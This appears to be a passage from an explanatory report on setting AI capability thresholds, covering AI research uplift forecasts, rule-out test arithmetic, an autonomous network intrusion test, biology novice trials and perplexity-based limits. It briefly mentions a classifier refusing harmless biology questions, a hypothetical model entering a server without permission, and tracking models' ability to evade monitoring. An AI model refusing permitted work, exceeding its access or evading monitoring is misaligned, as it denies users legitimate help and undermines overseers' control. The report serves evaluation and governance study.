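The little public evidence about Fable 5.2, the current version, fits METR's description. On the research tasks in Epoch AI's November test, it and the other models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. The speedup METR's pilot study found with Fable 5 came from a task with clear feedback, which suits these models.

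### Forecasts based on the same estimates

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research also affect forecasts of when AI will take over that research. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

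The forecasts have since become shorter. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In mid-2026, AI Futures Project published an update on uplift and revenue that slightly shortened its forecasts and made the group somewhat more confident in them.

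The largest change came in November, when the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If the forecast is right, some model will meet the first condition of Anthropic's threshold within about a year.

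An error in the estimate of uplift can shift a forecast like this by years. Greenblatt wrote in April that the Automated Coder was probably about four years away, but that the median would fall to about 1.3 years if Anthropic's staff were truly getting as much done as if they worked four times as fast.

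## Setting and applying thresholds when the measures disagree

Anthropic's decision about automated research concerned one company's models and one kind of risk. Developers face the same difficulty with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability limits that all leading developers would share. In each case, someone has to decide in advance which evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

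### What each kind of evidence can establish

Practitioners' impressions are most useful as warnings. If an engineer reports that a model got into a server it had no permission to use, the developer can check the logs and may discover an ability that no test covered. The developer learns very little from a lack of such reports, because hardly anyone has asked the model to try.

Failing a benchmark can show that a model lacks a skill it would need to be dangerous. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because real misuse involves obstacles that test makers leave out. A complete demonstration, such as breaking into a realistic network, is stronger evidence than a score because it shows that the model can do the whole task, at least under the conditions of the test. A dozen failed attempts don't rule out an ability that a patient attacker could use, since a model with a 22%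 success rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Many thresholds concern how much a model helps people. Trials measure this, but the results often arrive after developers have replaced the model.

### The arithmetic of a rule-out test

Many tests in developers' safety documents are rule-out tests. A model that fails one is probably below the threshold, but passing doesn't show that the model has reached it.

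Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is above a threshold. Models above the threshold pass the test 99% of the time, and models below it pass 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is above the threshold after each result:

after a pass: (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 10.9%

after a failure: (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 1.1%

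Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be above the threshold and 900 below. Of the 909 that pass, 99 are above it, or about 11%, which is only slightly more than the 10% among all the models. Of the 91 that fail, only one is above it.

A failure is therefore still good news, but models rarely fail a saturated test. In the table, the 10% suspicion and the 99% pass rate for models above the threshold stay fixed, and only the pass rate for models below it varies.

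| Models below the threshold that pass | Chance that the test gives a failure | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

A new, hard test will probably clear a harmless model, and a pass on it is a real warning. In the last row, neither a pass nor a fail is informative. Running additional saturated tests doesn't help much. Ten straight passes on tests like the one in the third row would raise the suspicion from 10% to 22% if the tests were independent, but tests of similar skills are not.

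The calculation also assumes that a model above the threshold nearly always shows its ability. But a weak harness or a tight token limit can lower a score, as earlier sections described. If these problems made 30% of the models above the threshold fail the hard test in the first row, a model that failed would still have a 4% chance of being above the threshold, instead of 0.1%. A developer that wants to be reassured by a failure should therefore give the model its best harness, a generous token limit and several attempts.

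Nobody can measure the starting figure of 10%, and people will disagree about it. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 9% after the model failed the saturated test. The developer should write down its starting figure before testing, so that it can't adjust the figure to suit the result.

### Dangerous abilities that users don't see

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported how three OpenAI models had performed on its hardest simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the work took specialists five months and that they expected the network to withstand attacks for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of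 the three models, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours and cost about $50.

Three conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Easy conditions suit a rule-out test, because a model that fails even with a head start is very unlikely to succeed without one. However, they make a success harder to interpret. These results don't show that someone with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company, but they leave little doubt that the underlying ability exists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded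 by urging organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

The jump from no successes to all successes is typical of tasks with many successive steps, where a model can improve for months before it completes one. A tester who recorded only whether the attack succeeded would have had no warning of the jump. Recording how far each run got would give some warning and also show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at the first obstacle or the last.

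People who used GPT-6.2 Astra for ordinary professional work would not have guessed any of this. Epoch AI's staff, who are skilled testers, had found it no better than GPT-6 Astra at their own tasks, and typical users would be even less likely to notice a gain in hacking ability.

Suppose one session in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to attack a network. If 10,000 people each try a new model in 20 sessions, about two of those 200,000 sessions will include such an attempt, and the model's safeguards will probably block both. The attackers are also unlikely to post reviews. A dull reception is then equally likely whether or not the model can break into networks, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it could should still think so. An excited reception is no better evidence if people are excited about the model's writing.

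### High scores that help novices less than expected

In biology, test scores can overstate how much a model helps people in practice. The leading reasoning model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting, even on questions in their own specialities. A company could easily conclude from such a score that the model would make beginners capable of laboratory work.

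Beginners do gain a lot from AI on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without a biology background difficult written or programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better still when they answered alone, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

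The effect in a real laboratory was far smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to have either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks stood in for procedures that worry biosecurity specialists. Participants had some choice about which tasks to attempt, but parts of the work opened only after they had succeeded at an earlier task. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

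The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

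So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had a 10% suspicion that AI doubles those odds. With a 5% risk of a false positive, the finding of no significant difference lowers the suspicion only to 7%:

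(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.0%

That is a poor rule-out test, even though it took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. The records of partial progress were more informative. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had reached that step.

The participants' impressions were fairly sensible. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model.

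Many people attribute the weak result to tacit knowledge, the practical skills that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later analyzed the participants' conversations and, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a second cause. The models often gave wrong advice, so some novices who seemed to have failed at the bench had started from a plan that could not work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so it is unsafe to apply the trial's result to them. But the analysis compared advice, and nobody has shown that novices with a 2026 model would finish more often.

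According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the help measured in those trials was one reason the company put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier trials of this kind had only perhaps eight to ten participants.

Trials with experts and trials with novices measure different things. An expert can recognise wrong advice, ask a precise follow-up and carry out the procedure, so a model that does little for a student might still save a trained team months. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up experienced researchers' work. A threshold for biological risk should therefore specify both the kind of person and the kind of help, because the same model could meet a threshold of "gives meaningful assistance" for a virologist but not for an undergraduate.

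### Limits based on perplexity

Each threshold discussed so far concerns one danger. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on general capability that all developers would share (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

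For the measurement they suggest perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a text it has never seen, and at each point record the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures perplexity, where lower is better, on private code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

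The measure gives a continuous number that doesn't saturate the way a fixed set of test questions does, and a developer can take it before the model is a finished product. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

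Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems and write code. Some of the figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), where the last column is Anthropic's capability index.

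| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A model with a high loss can still be capable. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

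Kaplan adds that companies could move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives an absurd but valid example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each measures loss on its own code, but they can compare how fast the losses fall. Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

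The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Users and benchmarks both registered large gains in those years. The loss has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov used 19 open models from January 2025 to July 2026 to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models of the period. If that ratio also held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, which might still be worthwhile. Ivanov is unsure that the ratio would hold, especially once a cap had made reinforcement learning the only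 way to improve models.

Perplexity would work better as an early signal than as a limit by itself. If a new model's loss fell sharply, its developer could be required to prepare stronger safeguards and run the full set of tests before reinforcement learning begins. The developer would still have to test the finished model even if the loss stayed flat. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to track several quantities together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

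### What to do about each kind of disagreement

The table covers the main ways evidence about a new version can conflict. The provisional decision applies only until someone runs the next test.

| Disagreement | Likely causes | Next test | Safer provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, users notice nothing | Users' tasks were already easy; a product fault; contaminated questions | Both versions on saved hard tasks, with the product's settings fixed | Treat the new version as more capable |
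| Users report a leap, scores stay flat | A saturated test; better performance on long jobs; a more pleasant style | Longer, harder tasks, with experts judging correctness | Treat the new version as more capable |
| The model shows a dangerous ability, users are unimpressed | Ordinary use never touches the ability, or safeguards block it | The same test with defenders present and no head start | Apply the stronger safeguards |
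| Test scores are high, a trial finds little help | Hands-on obstacles; poor questions from novices; a small trial or an old model | A larger trial with the current model, and one with experts | Keep the safeguards |
| Staff feel much faster, finished work has grown less | Extra tasks of low value; delays at a later stage | Trace the claimed contributions; compare two versions on the same work | Assume the threshold is near and test more often |
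| Two testers get different scores | Different harness, effort or token limits | Both models in the stronger setup | Use the higher score |
| Loss stays flat, capability rises | Reinforcement learning | Tests of the finished model | Ignore the flat loss |

Almost every entry in the last column rests on the assumption that the model is more dangerous than the weaker evidence suggests. That assumption is reasonable only if missing a threshold crossing is worse than raising a false alarm.

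### Missed crossings and false alarms

Let p be the chance that a model is above the threshold, M the cost of missing a crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worth applying when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

The next table applies this rule to the saturated test from earlier, where the suspicion is 11% after a pass and 1.1% after a failure.

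| A missed crossing costs | Apply safeguards if suspicion exceeds | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much as a false alarm | 17% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 50 times as much | 2% | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The test result changes the decision only for a developer with the view in the middle row. A developer with the view in the first row will release the model without safeguards whatever the result, and should look for a harder test. One with the view in the third row would need several independent failures before it relaxed its safeguards. A quick way to find out whether a test matters is to ask the company which result would change its decision.

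The drawbacks of caution are hard to estimate, but a few recent decisions give some idea of them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Six weeks is a long delay for a company with strong competitors. Caution also hurts users when a classifier refuses harmless questions, as happened to biologists using Fable 5, and security teams may lose a tool that would have helped them find their own weaknesses. Frequent false alarms can also lead staff and governments to ignore later ones.

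A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed danger. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch, and a company that delays a model can still release it later. But nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and a successful attack on a hospital or a power company does its harm before anyone can withdraw the model. For abilities like these, a ratio well above 5 seems a reasonable minimum, although companies and governments should set the figure openly.

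### Why staff judgement should not decide alone

As tests saturate, companies rely more on their staff's judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, found that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Judgement has advantages because staff see a model fail at vague, week-long work that no benchmark includes, and they can notice a new ability before anyone has built a test for it.

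But informed people have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI. The specialists who built AISI's network expected it to resist the models for some time, but the Astra models defeated it on their first attempt. Before the laboratory trial, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the central tasks, but only 5% did. Because the errors go in both directions, a company has no simple way to correct for them.

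Outsiders also can't check a judgement the way they can rerun a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is even with unusual access. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A company's staff have a financial interest in the interpretation that permits a release, and they may not notice that this interest influences them.

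A threshold also has no fixed meaning if only staff judgement can decide whether a model has crossed it. If a company says a model crosses the threshold when it "could replace our researchers", its staff can expand their idea of a researcher's job each time a model masters part of it. Arena's voters appear to have raised their standards over 16 months without any incentive to do so. To prevent this, a company can describe in advance a few specific pieces of work that would count as crossing the threshold, and keep the description unchanged.

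Under a better rule, a credible warning from staff would be enough to trigger stronger safeguards or further tests, even when the scores are low. Removing safeguards should require evidence that an outsider can examine, such as the model's failure on a hard test in a strong harness, or a trial that found no effect and was large enough to detect one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that would make this more practical. The company intends to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators could then see the redacted evidence, though the public would still have to trust their summary of it.
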